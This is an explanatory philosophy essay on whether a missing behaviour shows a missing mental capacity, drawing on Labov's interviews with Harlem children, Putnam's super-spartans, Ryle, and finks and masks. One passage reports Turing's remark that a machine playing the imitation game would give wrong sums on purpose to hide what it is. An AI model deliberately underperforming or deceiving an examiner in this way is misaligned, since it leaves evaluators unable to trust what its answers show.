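# Judging minds by behaviour when the conditions for showing it are withheld

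## What are behavioural criteria for mental capacities?

A behavioural criterion is a behaviour whose presence or absence people use to judge whether a being has some mental capacity. A teacher finds out whether a child knows a word by asking what it means, and a vet judges whether a dog is in pain partly by whether it guards a paw. Nobody can observe another being's understanding or pain directly, so most judgements about other minds rely on such criteria. Psychologists, linguists, philosophers and students of animal behaviour all depend on them, and all face the difficulty that a being may fail to do the expected thing either because it lacks the capacity or because the situation did not give it what it needed to show the capacity.

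### Leon's two interviews

A well-known example comes from Harlem in the 1960s. In *The Logic of Nonstandard English* (1969), the linguist William Labov attacked the theory of "verbal deprivation", which held that poor Black children in American cities heard so little well-formed speech at home that they started school with hardly any language. The theory drew on observations such as those of Carl Bereiter, a psychologist who ran a preschool programme with Siegfried Engelmann. Bereiter reported that four-year-olds in Urbana, Illinois, could not make statements of any kind, and he chose to treat them as if they had no language at all.

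Labov's reply centres on two interviews with an eight-year-old, Leon, both of which appear in *Academic Ignorance and Black Intelligence*, the version of the essay published in *The Atlantic* in 1972. The interviewer, Clarence Robins, was a Black man raised in Harlem who had worked for over a year with a group of older boys, the Thunderbirds, and now wanted to interview their younger brothers. He asked Leon whether he had ever been in a fight, whether anybody ever picked on him or hit him, and whether he had ever hit anybody. Leon said "Nope" to almost everything and that he didn't know to the rest.

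For the next interview Robins changed four things. He brought potato chips, which made the occasion more like a party, and Leon's best friend, Gregory, who was also eight. He got down on the floor of Leon's room, which by Labov's estimate cut his height from six feet two to three feet six. He also brought up taboo words and topics himself, to show Leon that nothing said into the microphone would get him into trouble. This time Leon traded insults about people's fathers, argued with Gregory about whether Allah was God or the son of God, and interrupted so often that the two boys were talking to each other as much as to Robins.

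Since the same man asked the questions both times, an unfamiliar or hostile tester cannot explain the difference. (Labov also prints an interview in which a friendly white adult puts a toy in front of a different boy, who is silent for up to twenty seconds at a time.) The case involves only one boy, and because Robins made all four changes at once, we cannot tell which of them mattered.

Hall, Cole and colleagues (1977), in *Variations in Young Children's Use of Language*, tried to reproduce the effect with better controls. They took 24 Harlem preschoolers, aged three and four, round a supermarket in a shopping cart, in pairs, and chatted with them about the food. Back in class, the children told their teacher about the trip. The children produced 5.8 spontaneous utterances a minute in the supermarket, compared with 2.4 in the classroom. They also attended to more of an adult's questions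 (92.2% against 65.7%) and used more grammatical structures (6.9 against 3.8).

This is good evidence that Leon was not an isolated case, though the comparison has its own flaw. The children in the classroom had to remember the groceries, which the children in the supermarket could see. Remembering is an auxiliary demand, something a task requires beyond the capacity it is meant to test, and it could account for part of the gap. A smaller follow-up has the same problem. Eight of the children played shop inside the school, and they talked freely while unpacking the goods (4.5 spontaneous utterances a minute) but not when a "lady shopper" asked them what the shop had in stock, with the shelves out of view (1.4). So being in school was not enough to quiet them. It is unclear whether the quizzing or the remembering made them talk less, and Hall and colleagues considered eight children too few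 for statistics.

### Capacity, opportunity and performance

Here, a capacity is a standing power to do or undergo something mental, such as counting, understanding others or feeling pain. A being can have a capacity without using it. A Portuguese speaker, for example, still knows the language while asleep or in a meeting held in English.

Leon's second interview is evidence about what he could do at the first only because of this feature of capacities. A child does not learn the grammar of a language between two visits from an interviewer, so if Leon could argue and joke at the second, he almost certainly had the ability to do so at the first. The inference would be much weaker for something a child can learn in an afternoon, because he might have learned it between the interviews.

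Robins supplied display conditions, which are what a being that already has a capacity needs in order to show it. These can be a motive, a suitable body, a familiar tester, a task it can understand or, for Leon, a friend and some assurance that talking was safe. Formation conditions are what a being needs in order to acquire the capacity, and for language these include years of hearing other people speak. Labov and the deprivation theorists could agree about what the children did in front of a tester, but they disagreed, largely over which kind of condition the children had lacked. Bereiter and his allies thought the children's homes lacked formation conditions. Labov answered that the children heard talk all day, and that the tests lacked display conditions.

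Noam Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) distinguishes competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the actual use of language in concrete situations. Memory limits, distraction, shifts of attention and slips affect performance, so a transcript of what someone said is an imperfect guide to what they know. Psychologists have since extended "competence" to any underlying capacity and "performance" to what a being does on a particular occasion under particular constraints. Chomsky's examples are mostly limits inside the speaker, but the wider usage also covers social constraints like Leon's.

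Another experiment by Hall and colleagues shows the gap within one sitting. Four-year-olds, Black and white, listened to short illustrated stories and then retold them. Without prompting, they gave about 25% of the information in the story. When the experimenter then asked questions about the same story, the figure rose to 63%. The children remembered much that they left out of their retelling, so a tester who stopped there would have greatly underestimated their memory.

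People easily conclude that a child cannot do something because the child does not do it in a particular setting. Labov examined this inference in a 1971 talk to teachers in Hawaii, which a journal republished as *Finding out about children's language* (2024). At one mainland school, kindergarten children had to tell a story about a photograph of a street. Most said almost nothing. A girl named Eunice said only "Ball", after several silences and a series of commands. Labov then visited with a rabbit under his coat, told some of the children that it was nervous and needed talking to, and left them alone with it and a running tape recorder. One boy, James, was soon explaining that the more nervous Harold made the rabbit, the more it would die and the more Harold would have to pay in doctor's bills.

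The rabbit demonstration is slightly weaker than it looks. James had been one of the most talkative children in the original test, so his speech to the rabbit does not show what Eunice could have done. Labov says that in later trials he always began with the least verbal child in the class, but the conversation he prints is not Eunice's. He also grants that a teacher who reports that a child does not know the words "knife", "fork" and "spoon" is accurate about how the child behaves in her presence, which may be just what she needs to predict the next lesson. She is mistaken when she treats that prediction as a measurement of what the child knows.

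### The argument from non-display

The reasoning behind a verdict like Bereiter's can be set out in three lines. Call it the argument from non-display.

1. The being did not show the behaviour in this test.
2. If the being had the capacity, it would have shown the behaviour in this test.
3. Therefore, the being lacks the capacity.

If both premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The first premise is usually a matter of record, and Labov did not dispute it. He thought Bereiter's observations were genuine and said that anyone could reproduce them in any classroom. **Premise 2 fails when the display conditions are missing.** It is a claim about what would have happened, so a transcript of the test cannot establish it. Supporting it requires knowing what the being needs in order to act and whether the test provided it. Premise 2 was false in Leon's first interview, because he had the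 capacity but stayed quiet.

People seldom state premise 2, which may be why it has lasted so long. In the first of the six steps Labov finds in their reasoning, deprivation theorists infer a lack of verbal capacity directly from a child's response in a "formal and threatening situation". Labov told an audience in Hawaii that teachers in Guam who spoke both English and Chamorro, the local language, had concluded from the same kind of test that many of their pupils knew neither.

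The argument from non-display works when premise 2 is true, and Labov uses it himself. Suppose a teacher wants to know whether her pupils have the English past-tense ending *-ed*. In the Black English that Labov studied, a pronunciation rule often drops the final consonant, so a child may know the ending and still not pronounce it. Hawaiian pidgin has no such rule. It marks the past of regular verbs with a separate word (*I wen grab 'im*), and a speaker who knew the ending would pronounce it clearly. So in Hawaii, he says, "If you don't hear it, it's probably not there at all". The missing sound is better evidence there that a speaker doesn't know the ending, because a speaker who knew it would be less likely to leave it out.

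Running a bad test for longer does not help either. Labov describes work by Michael Cole and his associates among the Kpelle of Liberia, in which people who had not been to school tried to memorise twenty objects. They recalled eight or ten and never grouped them by category, however many trials they had. When the interviewer held each object over a chair as he presented it, recall rose to seventeen or eighteen and people grouped the objects by category. A single chair for all the objects reportedly worked as well as one chair per category, which suggests that the chairs did not give the categories away. Labov admits that nobody understood the effect, but it shows that people can fail a test repeatedly because the same condition is missing each time.

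But pointing out something odd about a test isn't enough to reject premise 2. Many people in the 1960s thought it obvious that giving intelligence tests in standard English would lower the scores of children who spoke Black English. In a series of studies that Hall and colleagues review, Lorene Quay gave the Stanford-Binet test to Black children in Philadelphia in both dialects and found no such effect. Other researchers, using a test of basic concepts, found a large one. A suspected display condition is a hypothesis, and we can check it by supplying the condition and seeing whether the result changes, as Robins did with Leon.

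### Passing and failing the imitation game

Much confusion about behavioural criteria comes from failing to distinguish sufficient criteria from necessary ones. A criterion is sufficient for a capacity if everything that meets it has the capacity, and necessary if everything that has the capacity meets it. Fluent, inventive argument is an excellent sufficient criterion for command of a language, but a very poor necessary one if the argument has to take place in one particular interview. The argument from non-display needs the criterion to be necessary, at least under the conditions of the test, because premise 2 is that claim applied to one being.

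The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the most famous behavioural criterion. Turing (1950) began with a party game in which an interrogator puts written questions to a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead him. Turing then gave the man's part to a machine, which would do well if the interrogator went wrong as often as before. He replaced the question "Can machines think?" with the question of whether a machine could do this.

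Turing's interrogator cannot see, touch or hear the players, so a machine is not disadvantaged by lacking a face or a voice. One of his sample exchanges shows how inferring capacities directly from behaviour can mislead. Asked to add 34957 to 70764, the player waits about thirty seconds and answers 105621. The correct sum is 105721. An examiner would mark the player down in arithmetic, but Turing later explains that a machine built for the game would make mistakes on purpose, because perfect accuracy would reveal that it was a machine.

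Turing then raises the objection that the game is weighted against the machine. A man who tried to pass himself off as a calculating machine would do badly, betrayed at once by his slow and faulty arithmetic, and nobody would conclude that the man could not think. Might machines not do something that deserves the name of thinking and yet is very different from what people do? Turing calls this a very strong objection. His answer is that it need not worry us if a machine does manage to play the game well. So he offers the game as a sufficient criterion and declines to offer it as a necessary one. A machine that fails may still think. (Whether success really is sufficient is a separate dispute, and a long one.)

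Turing had made a related plea three years earlier, in a lecture to the London Mathematical Society that KubeDojo's *The Imitation Game*, an online chapter on his work, dates to 20 February 1947. Some mathematical results imply that a machine which must never give a wrong answer will sometimes give no answer, and critics took this to show that machines could not be intelligent. Turing asked for fair play, arguing that human mathematicians also make blunders and examiners do not fail them for it, so machines should not have to be infallible. He added that a mathematician has had a long training from other people, and that a machine would likewise need contact with human beings to adapt to their standards. This second request goes beyond how a performance is scored to the conditions under which a capacity forms. A machine that never had such contact might really lack the capacity, and a test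 it failed would then be accurate.

### Soundness and fairness

That last possibility is a reason to separate two questions about any verdict of this kind. The first is whether the inference is sound, meaning that its premises are true and its conclusion follows. The second is whether the verdict is fair to the being judged, which depends on what "fair" means and on how people use the verdict.

Whether a test supports a sound conclusion is a separate question from whether it treats the child fairly. Labov accepts that children in the inner-city schools were on average more than two years behind the national norm in reading. A test that finds a boy unable to read a page may support a sound conclusion about his reading, but it can still be unfair to hold the result against him if nobody taught him properly. In the kindergarten test with the photograph, every child got the same picture and the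 same instructions, which is fair in one ordinary sense, but the conclusion about their language was unsound. Because of those results, the school gave up a method of teaching reading that built on the children's own speech and bought Engelmann's programme instead, so James and his friends spent twenty minutes a day practising saying "This is a clock".

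## Can a mental capacity exist without ever being displayed?

Leon eventually spoke, and so showed that he knew English. But a being might also have a capacity that it never shows to anyone. This idea fits common sense, since a glass can be fragile and never break. But in the middle of the twentieth century, many philosophers tied the mind so closely to behaviour that the idea became doubtful. If being in pain simply is behaving in certain ways, then a being that never behaves in those ways is never in pain, and the argument from non-display can hardly lead to a false conclusion.

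### Logical behaviourism, Ryle and Wittgenstein

Logical behaviourism holds that any statement about a mind, such as "Jones is in pain", means the same as some statement about what the person does or would do. Hilary Putnam's *Brains and Behavior* (1965), first given as a talk in 1961, traces the doctrine to the Vienna positivists of about 1930. Logicians had found a way to replace talk about numbers with talk about sets (the number two, for example, became the set of all two-membered sets), and the positivists hoped to replace talk about minds with talk about behaviour in the same way. The logicians worked out their translation in detail, but nobody ever produced one for statements about minds.

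By the time Putnam spoke, the doctrine's defenders had weakened their claims. They held that some links between pain and behaviour follow from the meaning of the word "pain", for instance that people in pain normally wince. They also held that a full translation of mental terms into behavioural terms fails only because the mental terms are vaguer.

Textbooks often count the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle as a logical behaviourist. In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) attacks the idea that the mind is a hidden place where ghostly events cause our movements. He argues that many of the words that seem to name such events really describe dispositions, what a person is able or liable to do in various circumstances. A cow is a ruminant even when it isn't chewing, and a man can know French while he is asleep. This means, roughly, that if someone spoke to him in French or showed him a French newspaper,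 he would answer sensibly, act appropriately or translate it. Ryle calls a statement like "he knows French" an "inference-ticket" because it lets us infer that the man understood a French telegram from the fact that he read it, without first discovering a hidden process.

Julia Tanney argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* that Ryle, contrary to textbook accounts, never offered to define mental words in terms of behaviour. An open-ended list of things would bear out "Jones believes the earth is round", including silent imaginings as well as remarks and actions. Ryle also accepted that people dream and can think in words they never speak aloud.

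In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote, "An 'inner process' stands in need of outward criteria." On the usual reading, he is explaining how people can share the use of a word for something inner. A community can have the word "pain" only if its members have some public way of telling when it applies. Such criteria can mislead in a particular case, as when an actor groans on stage, and using them doesn't make pain the same thing as groaning.

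A man who lies still with a headache and tells nobody is a difficult case for logical behaviourism, but not for Ryle or Wittgenstein. A logical behaviourist has to find something the man would do in other circumstances and say that having the headache consists in that, so even this view counts possible behaviour as well as actual behaviour. Ryle can treat the headache as a private episode, because his account of dispositions mainly concerns words like "know" and "believe". Wittgenstein needs only a community in which people generally complain of headaches and hold their heads.

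### Pain and polio

Putnam begins his attack with the names of diseases. Doctors once recognised polio by its symptoms. After researchers discovered that a virus caused it, doctors said that some patients who had shown every symptom but did not have the virus had never had polio. If "polio" had simply meant the symptoms, these doctors would have been contradicting themselves. Earlier doctors who said "I believe polio is caused by a virus" would also have been wrong, because some cases with the symptoms had another cause. One could reply that the word changed its meaning when the virus was found, but the earlier doctors would still have been wrong, and they seem to have been right. Putnam thinks it much more natural to say that "polio" had always meant whatever disease is normally responsible for those symptoms.

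Defining a disease by its cause allows the disease to occur without its usual symptoms. Putnam imagines researchers who find the virus behind multiple sclerosis, then learn that the disease has quite different symptoms when the average temperature is lower. They could then describe a colder world in which multiple sclerosis doesn't normally produce the familiar symptoms. He thinks "pain" works in much the same way. We explain the word by mentioning winces and cries, but we use it for the feeling that normally causes them, and "causes are not logical constructions out of their effects".

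Putnam himself points out that the comparison has a limit, because a man can have polio without knowing it but can't have a severe pain without knowing it. Putnam explains this by saying that anyone who cannot tell his situation apart from being in pain is in pain. The same isn't true of pink elephants, because a person can be unable to tell a hallucinated elephant from a real one when no elephant is there. This special knowledge of pain therefore doesn't support the idea that pain consists of behaviour.

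But the disease argument doesn't prove that pain nobody ever shows is possible. A defender could agree that pain causes wincing and still insist that, as a matter of meaning, it must *normally* do so. Putnam uses science fiction to argue against this fallback position.

### The super-spartans and the X-worlders

Putnam asks us to imagine a community of "super-spartans", adults who have trained themselves to suppress all involuntary pain behaviour. They don't wince, scream, clench their fists or sweat. When they admit to being in pain, they speak in pleasant, well-modulated voices. They dislike pain as much as we do and say that behaving this way takes great willpower, but they believe they have important ideological reasons for it.

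A logical behaviourist might answer that super-spartan children would still cry, and that this untrained behaviour entitles us to say the species feels pain. Putnam then changes the story so that, after millions of years, the children are born fully acculturated. They can already speak, know the multiplication table, have political opinions and share the belief that one must not show pain. The species now has no untrained pain behaviour, but Putnam thinks it would be absurd to conclude that its members can't feel pain.

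To bring out the absurdity, he supposes that we convert one adult super-spartan to our way of life. The convert starts to wince and cry out, and reports that his pains are no more intense than before, and perhaps less so now that he can express them. The logical behaviourist would have to say that this man has revealed a natural pain response in the whole species, so it is proper to say that the others feel pain too. On this view, if he had never lived, and we had only indirect, theoretical evidence about the others, it would have been improper to say so. That is hard to accept, because whether one super-spartan's burnt hand hurts can't depend on whether another changed his mind. The convert gives us evidence about pains that already existed, much as Leon's second interview gave evidence about what he could have said at his first.

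In the "X-world", people have been super-spartans for so long that they have also stopped talking about pain. They pretend not to know the word or what it refers to. An X-worlder may think that if the pain lasts another minute he will scream, and that screaming would disgrace his whole family, but he shows no sign of this. Putnam concludes that, if the story contains no hidden contradiction, no statement about behaviour follows from "X has a pain", "not even a behavioral statement with a 'normally' or a 'probably' in it". Pains do cause behaviour, but which behaviour depends on the person's beliefs, desires and ideals.

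Putnam also explains why people find it so tempting to deny this. They confuse what must be true for us to talk about pain as we do with what must be true for pain to exist. If we explain "pain" as the feeling that people normally show by wincing or saying "ouch", then people who use the word as we do must sometimes have winced or said "ouch". But it doesn't follow that wherever anyone has ever been in pain, someone must have winced. Similarly, astronomers couldn't have named Neptune without some means of detecting it, but the planet existed long before anyone had the means.

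### Could anyone find out?

A critic may object that the X-world story is untestable, because nobody could distinguish X-worlders from people who really don't know what pain is. Putnam answers that they are indistinguishable only *by their overt behaviour*, which leaves other methods, such as examining their brains.

Putnam's first suggestion is deliberately too simple. Suppose a characteristic spike of electrical activity accompanies pain in ordinary human brains, and we find the same spike in X-worlders. The critic can reply that we have checked this correlation only in people who admit to feeling pain, and that X-worlders may be different. Putnam accepts this objection because a spike could have almost any cause.

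Putnam then imagines that human brains give off "V-waves", which scientists can decode into a person's unspoken thoughts. The same simple code turns the V-waves of X-worlders into coherent English, in which they complain of pain. Chance would not produce coherent English, and if there is no other likely explanation, we should accept that the X-worlders are hiding their pain. Putnam compares this with how we know there is cadmium in the sun. Nobody has heated cadmium there to check that it produces the usual spectral lines, but the inference fits a large body of theory tested elsewhere.

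New evidence could still overturn the conclusion. Putnam imagines that X-worlders also give off "W-waves", which decode as gloating that the V-waves have fooled the Earthlings. Scientists would then have good reason to doubt that the correlations found in humans hold for X-worlders. His rule is that if a being is in the same state as a human in pain in every respect known to matter, we shouldn't assume further relevant differences without a reason to suspect them.

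V-waves are fictional, but the argument needs only the possibility of such evidence. From outside, a perfectly disciplined X-worlder looks just like a being that feels nothing, and we could tell them apart only with a theory tested on people who do report their pains. Doctors face a version of this problem with patients who cannot move.

### Is suppressed behaviour still a disposition?

The strongest reply to the super-spartan example is that super-spartans do have a disposition to show pain. In *Behaviourism*, an article in the philosophy magazine *Think*, Rowland Stout argues that being in pain is being disposed to behave in certain ways, and that people can have this disposition without showing it in their actual circumstances. Super-spartans have a reason to keep still, and they would scream if they no longer had that reason.

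Putnam's story supports Stout here. The convert is a super-spartan whose reason for hiding pain has lapsed, and he starts to wince. The X-worlder who worries that he is about to scream also seems strongly inclined to. The stories therefore describe pain without pain *behaviour*, but not clearly pain without any disposition to behave.

However, Stout's reply explains one mental state by referring to others. He says that people in pain are disposed to show it "if it is both appropriate and possible to do so", and whether it is appropriate for a super-spartan depends on what super-spartans believe and value. Tanney sets out the general difficulty that any proposed translation of a mental statement fails if the circumstances change slightly, and the relevant circumstances may include other facts about the person's mind. This reliance on other mental states defeats a logical behaviourist who hoped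 to translate mental talk into purely behavioural talk. On Tanney's reading, it isn't a problem for Ryle, because he wasn't attempting that translation.

Stout also considers a being that would not express pain in any circumstances, and he doubts that it would be in pain. He points out that calling a pain unbearable means that the sufferer can't bear it stoically, which is a fact about how the sufferer is disposed to behave. He suggests extending the point to all pain, because pain is the kind of state that becomes unbearable in its extreme forms. This is less convincing than his first reply, because at most it shows that one way of describing severe pain refers to behaviour. A mild toothache is still a pain even if the sufferer bears it easily.

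### The Weather Watchers

In *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson makes experience, not behaviour, the mark of the mental. He defines a mental being as one capable of experience, given appropriate stimulation, so someone in dreamless sleep still qualifies. He acknowledges that he is stating an intuition here, not arguing for it.

His Weather Watchers are meant to have minds without even a suppressed disposition to behave. As Stout describes them, they have sensations, emotions, beliefs and desires, and their main interest is the weather. They moved about when young but literally took root as they grew older, and now they are incapable of any behaviour. Removing a taboo would not make them cry out, because no taboo is holding them back.

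The Weather Watchers story is persuasive because most of us have sat still and watched the sky with plenty going on in our minds, so a creature that does nothing else seems easy to imagine. But a person who sits still could stand up, and would if it started to hail, so imagining our own stillness isn't the same as imagining a life without dispositions to act. According to Stout, Strawson accepts that examples like this take for granted what behaviourists deny. Stout in turn accepts that behaviourists must explain why we can't really make sense of the Weather Watchers, and that this is a major challenge.

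A follower of Ryle could also treat mental states as dispositions to think and feel as well as to act, as Owens (2014) does in a doctoral thesis that draws on Ryle. A Weather Watcher that longs for sunshine would feel pleased if the clouds parted, so it has a disposition that its surroundings sometimes trigger, though nobody else could tell. The drawback is that such a disposition need not produce anything other people can see. This view therefore allows a mind that no behavioural test could reveal, which is what Strawson wanted to show.

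### Could X-worlders have a word for pain?

Another objection is that X-worlders could not learn a word for pain. Wittgenstein considers the thought that if people showed no outward signs of pain, nobody could teach a child the word "toothache". Parents teach such words when a child cries or holds its cheek, but X-worlders never show such signs. The X-worlder who thinks "This pain is intolerable" would therefore seem to be using a word that has no meaning for him.

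Putnam avoids the problem by having X-worlders start life already knowing a language. Someone who doubts that words can have meaning without a history of shared use won't accept that. But the objection applies only to the X-worlder's silent remark, because his hand could still hurt if he had no words at all, as a newborn baby's can. We describe the X-world in a language we learned in the ordinary way from people who do cry out, so our word "pain" has all the outward criteria that Wittgenstein could require. Putnam's distinction applies here too, since the feeling could occur in the X-world even though the conditions for having the word are met in ours.

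### Finks and masks

Pain is something that happens to a being at a particular time, whereas most of the capacities in dispute elsewhere, such as counting or understanding French, are standing powers. For these we don't need X-worlders, only an account of what it takes to have a power while not using it. The obvious account is the *simple conditional analysis*:

> *x* is disposed to do *M* in *C* if and only if *x* would do *M* if *C* obtained.

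On the conditional analysis of dispositions, sugar is soluble if and only if it would dissolve if someone put it in water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) attributes this analysis to Ryle, among others, though Tanney would deny that Ryle meant it as a definition. If the analysis were correct, a tester who supplied the condition *C* and saw no *M* could conclude that the disposition was absent. Premise 2 of the argument from non-display would then be true by definition, as long as the tester had identified *C* correctly.

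The analysis fails because a test can interfere with what it is testing. In *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), David Lewis credits the decisive counterexample to the philosopher C. B. Martin. A disposition is "finkish" if it would vanish as soon as it was tested. Martin imagined a live electrical wire connected to a device, the electro-fink, which makes the wire dead whenever a conductor touches it. Until then the wire is live, yet it would not conduct if a conductor touched it. Lewis points out that a fast enough circuit-breaker could act as an electro-fink if the effect in question takes a little time, such as a current flowing long enough to electrocute someone.

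Lewis borrows a mental example from Saul Kripke called "killer yellow", an imaginary shade that, because of a quirk in our nervous systems, would instantly kill anyone who looked at it. A person could be disposed to have a sensation of yellow when shown a disc of that colour, but looking at the disc would destroy the disposition before it produced the sensation. No test with killer yellow could reveal this disposition, however good the person's eyesight was beforehand.

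Masks are more common. A mask leaves the disposition in place but blocks its usual effect. A fragile glass packed in foam is still fragile, although it won't break if knocked. *Teleological Dispositions* uses Alexander Bird's example of a person who swallows poison but survives by taking an antidote. The poison is still lethal. Ryle had already described a mental mask, though not by that name, when he said that we shouldn't stop saying that a man knows French because he fails to respond properly while "asleep, absent-minded, drunk or in a panic". If Stout is right that the super-spartans are disposed to show their pain, their resolve masks that disposition.

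The difference between a fink and a mask can matter in a classroom. Suppose a boy has learned a poem, but his mind goes blank when the teacher asks him to recite it. If he can recite it to a friend ten minutes later, his nerves masked what he knew. If the fright had wiped the poem from his memory, which is much less likely, it would have acted as a fink, and he would also fail a later test even though he knew the poem that morning.

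Both kinds of interference can also produce false positives. A reversed electro-fink makes a dead wire live whenever a conductor touches it, so the wire passes the test for a disposition that it lacked a moment earlier. Much the same happens when a pupil learns a rule from the wording of an exam question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a "mimicker", using an example of Lewis's. A styrofoam dish is not fragile, but it makes a distinctive sound when someone strikes it, and the Hater of Styrofoam, who is within earshot, comes and tears it apart. The dish breaks when struck, but only because of the Hater's temper. A pupil who copies a neighbour's answer mimics knowledge in a similar way.

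### Can the analysis be repaired?

Lewis's repair appeals to the intrinsic property that underlies a thing's disposition. Slightly simplified, it says that *x* is disposed to do *M* in *C* if and only if *x* has some intrinsic property *B* such that, if *C* obtained and *x* kept *B* for long enough, *C* and *B* together would cause *x* to do *M*. This gives the right answer for the live wire. It has free electrons, and it would conduct if it kept the properties that make it live while something touched it. But the repair doesn't help with the packed glass, which keeps its fragile structure throughout and still doesn't break. Markus Schlosser, in *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, agrees that Lewis deals with finks but not with masks, and proposes a further revision. Gebharter (2021), in *A causal Bayes net analysis of dispositions*, judged that no conditional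 account yet handled every counterexample satisfactorily.

Some philosophers think the packed glass is no counterexample to the simple analysis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen say that the glass is no longer disposed to break when struck, but is disposed to break when struck without the packing, as it would. Whoever is right about glass, this defence doesn't help someone who argues from a failed test that a capacity is missing. Applied to Leon, it means he wasn't disposed to chat in his first interview but was disposed to chat with Gregory there and potato chips on the floor. The deprivation theorists needed the much stronger claim that children like him had hardly any language.

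David Manley and Ryan Wasserman propose a different account, on which *x* is disposed to do *M* in *C* if it would do *M* in a suitable proportion of all the detailed situations in which *C* obtains. This fits how people judge that someone knows French, by how they cope with most ordinary conversations. It also explains why repeating the same test, as Cole did with the Kpelle, adds so little evidence, since every trial samples the same narrow kind of situation. However, it is hard to say what a proportion amounts to when there are infinitely many possible situations, and how much each should count.

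### General and specific abilities

The question is difficult partly because "can" has several meanings, which Ryle illustrates with swimming. John Doe can swim because he has learned and not forgotten. Richard Roe can swim in the sense that he could learn to. A woman can swim because her doctor no longer forbids it. A fish lying inert in the mud can still swim because nothing has disabled it.

Philosophers now often distinguish general from specific abilities. A *general ability* is a power that a being has across a range of suitable situations, even when it has no chance to use it. A *specific ability* is the power to do the thing here and now, with the body, equipment and opportunity it actually has. John Doe keeps his general ability to swim when he crosses a desert, but he has no specific ability to swim there. Richard Roe lacks even the general ability, because he would first need lessons.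 In the earlier terms, John Doe lacks display conditions, while Richard Roe lacks formation conditions.

One of Lewis's examples helps show why general abilities survive a change of surroundings. A sorcerer stands ready to protect a fragile glass with a spell if anyone strikes it. Another glass from the same production line has no such protection. Lewis assumes that a thing's dispositions depend on what it is like in itself, given the laws of nature. The sorcerer has done nothing yet, so the two glasses are exactly alike, and on that assumption they are equally fragile. General abilities seem to work the same way. Two children with the same knowledge of English have the same general ability to speak it, even if only one of them has the chance to speak.

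A being can also have both kinds of ability and still do nothing. Nothing stops a super-spartan from wincing, so he has the specific ability to show his pain but chooses not to. A patient paralysed by a drug lacks that specific ability. Both look to an observer like someone who feels no pain, but the super-spartan needs a reason to speak, while no reason would enable the patient to do so. Stout's phrase "appropriate and possible" covers both the reason and the ability, and a tester who has ensured only one of them has not yet given the capacity a fair chance to appear.

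### What a Rylean can conclude from silence

Ryle ties mental words to behaviour more closely than most philosophers now would, but even his followers can't consistently accept the argument from non-display. A lifetime of inactivity would rule out some dispositions, such as habits. To call a man a cigarette-smoker is to say that he has the habit, and a man who has never smoked a cigarette doesn't have it. But Ryle separates habits and tendencies from capacities, saying that "tends to" implies "can" but not the other way round. He allows that a puppy can swim without having been taught or having practised. A puppy that lives and dies far from water may therefore have a capacity that it never displays.

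To say that someone has a learned capacity, such as knowing French, is to make a set of "if" claims about what he would do in various situations. If nobody ever speaks French to him or shows him a French page, none of those situations arises, and we should expect his silence whether he knows the language or not. Rudolf Carnap's earlier and more cautious rule for the word "soluble" has a similar gap. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, the rule is that if a thing is put in water, then it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. The rule doesn't determine whether a lump that is never put in water is soluble.

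Ryle counts failure as evidence against a skill when the conditions are right. If a man is awake, sober, calm and willing, and he regularly fails to follow simple French, we should stop saying that he knows it. A Rylean therefore needs to know what prompted the man and what state he was in before concluding anything from his silence. The same applies to anyone who wants to say he knows French. Ryle takes "can", for this sort of skill, to mean that a person has learned it and not forgotten it, so evidence of French lessons or a childhood in Lyon would help, but the fact that nobody has ever tested him would not.

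## What does a missing behaviour show when nothing prompted it?

"Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is a common reply to anyone who infers from a failed test that a capacity is missing. The slogan comes from Victorian geology, as the philosopher Matthew Brewer explains in *Ancient Plates and Pirate Anchors*. In 1894, Henry Howorth proposed that some of the out-of-place boulders in England had been anchors on Danish pirate ships. Most geologists thought glaciers had carried them. If so, Howorth asked, where was the bank of rubble that a glacier leaves at its front edge? Thomas Sheppard replied that geologists had found a possible one, and that an ice sheet could have existed even without it. He quoted the slogan and credited it to another geologist, Dugald Bell.

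Bell didn't always follow it himself. In 1897 he argued against colleagues who thought the sea had once covered the land and that drifting ice had dropped the boulders. He said such a large sea would have left traces in innumerable places, but hardly any had been found. Sheppard and Bell could both be right, because one bank of rubble might easily disappear, while a sea that covered a country would be very unlikely to leave so few traces.

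### The law of likelihood

Elliott Sober (2009), in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence*, tests the slogan "absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence" with the law of likelihood. Under this law, an observation favours whichever of two hypotheses makes it more probable. The likelihood ratio, which is the observation's probability under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other, measures how strongly. If the ratio is 1, the observation favours neither.

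Taken literally, the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is false. If a being with some capacity is more likely to pass a test than a being without it, the being with the capacity is also less likely to fail, so a failure is evidence that the capacity is absent. In general, if one result would be evidence for a hypothesis, the opposite result must be evidence against it.

The two results needn't be equally strong evidence. Sober's main example is the search for fossils intermediate between two living species, which would suggest that the species share an ancestor. Suppose, for illustration, that such creatures certainly existed if there was a common ancestor, and had a 10% chance of existing if there wasn't. Suppose also that geologists have a one in a thousand chance of finding a fossil if the creatures existed. Finding one would then favour common ancestry by ten to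 one. Not finding one would give a ratio of about 0.999, which is too close to 1 to change anyone's mind. Sober thinks the slogan survives because people who say that something makes no difference often mean that it makes very little.

An everyday search can be much more informative. Brown and Key (2019), in *You look but do not find*, describe someone who thinks their keys may be on the bookshelf, looks, and sees only books. The person can reasonably conclude that the keys aren't there, because keys on a shelf are hard to miss. If the room had been dark, the person would have seen no keys even if the keys were on the shelf.

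### Eddington's fishing net

The astronomer Arthur Eddington (1939), in *The Philosophy of Physical Science*, imagined a search that could not have succeeded. A scientist who studies fish casts a net with a two-inch mesh and concludes from his catch that no sea creature is less than two inches long. An onlooker objects that there are plenty of smaller ones, but the net can't catch them.

In Sober's version, every fish in the catch is more than ten inches long. Suppose one hypothesis is that all the fish in the lake are that long, and the other is that only half are. If the net takes a random sample of fish of every size, a catch of ten long fish is about a thousand times as probable on the first hypothesis as on the second. But if the net can't hold anything under ten inches, a catch of long fish is certain on both hypotheses. The ratio is then 1, so the catch is no evidence about whether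 the lake contains short fish. We have to examine the net to find out whether it has this limit, because the fish alone can't show it.

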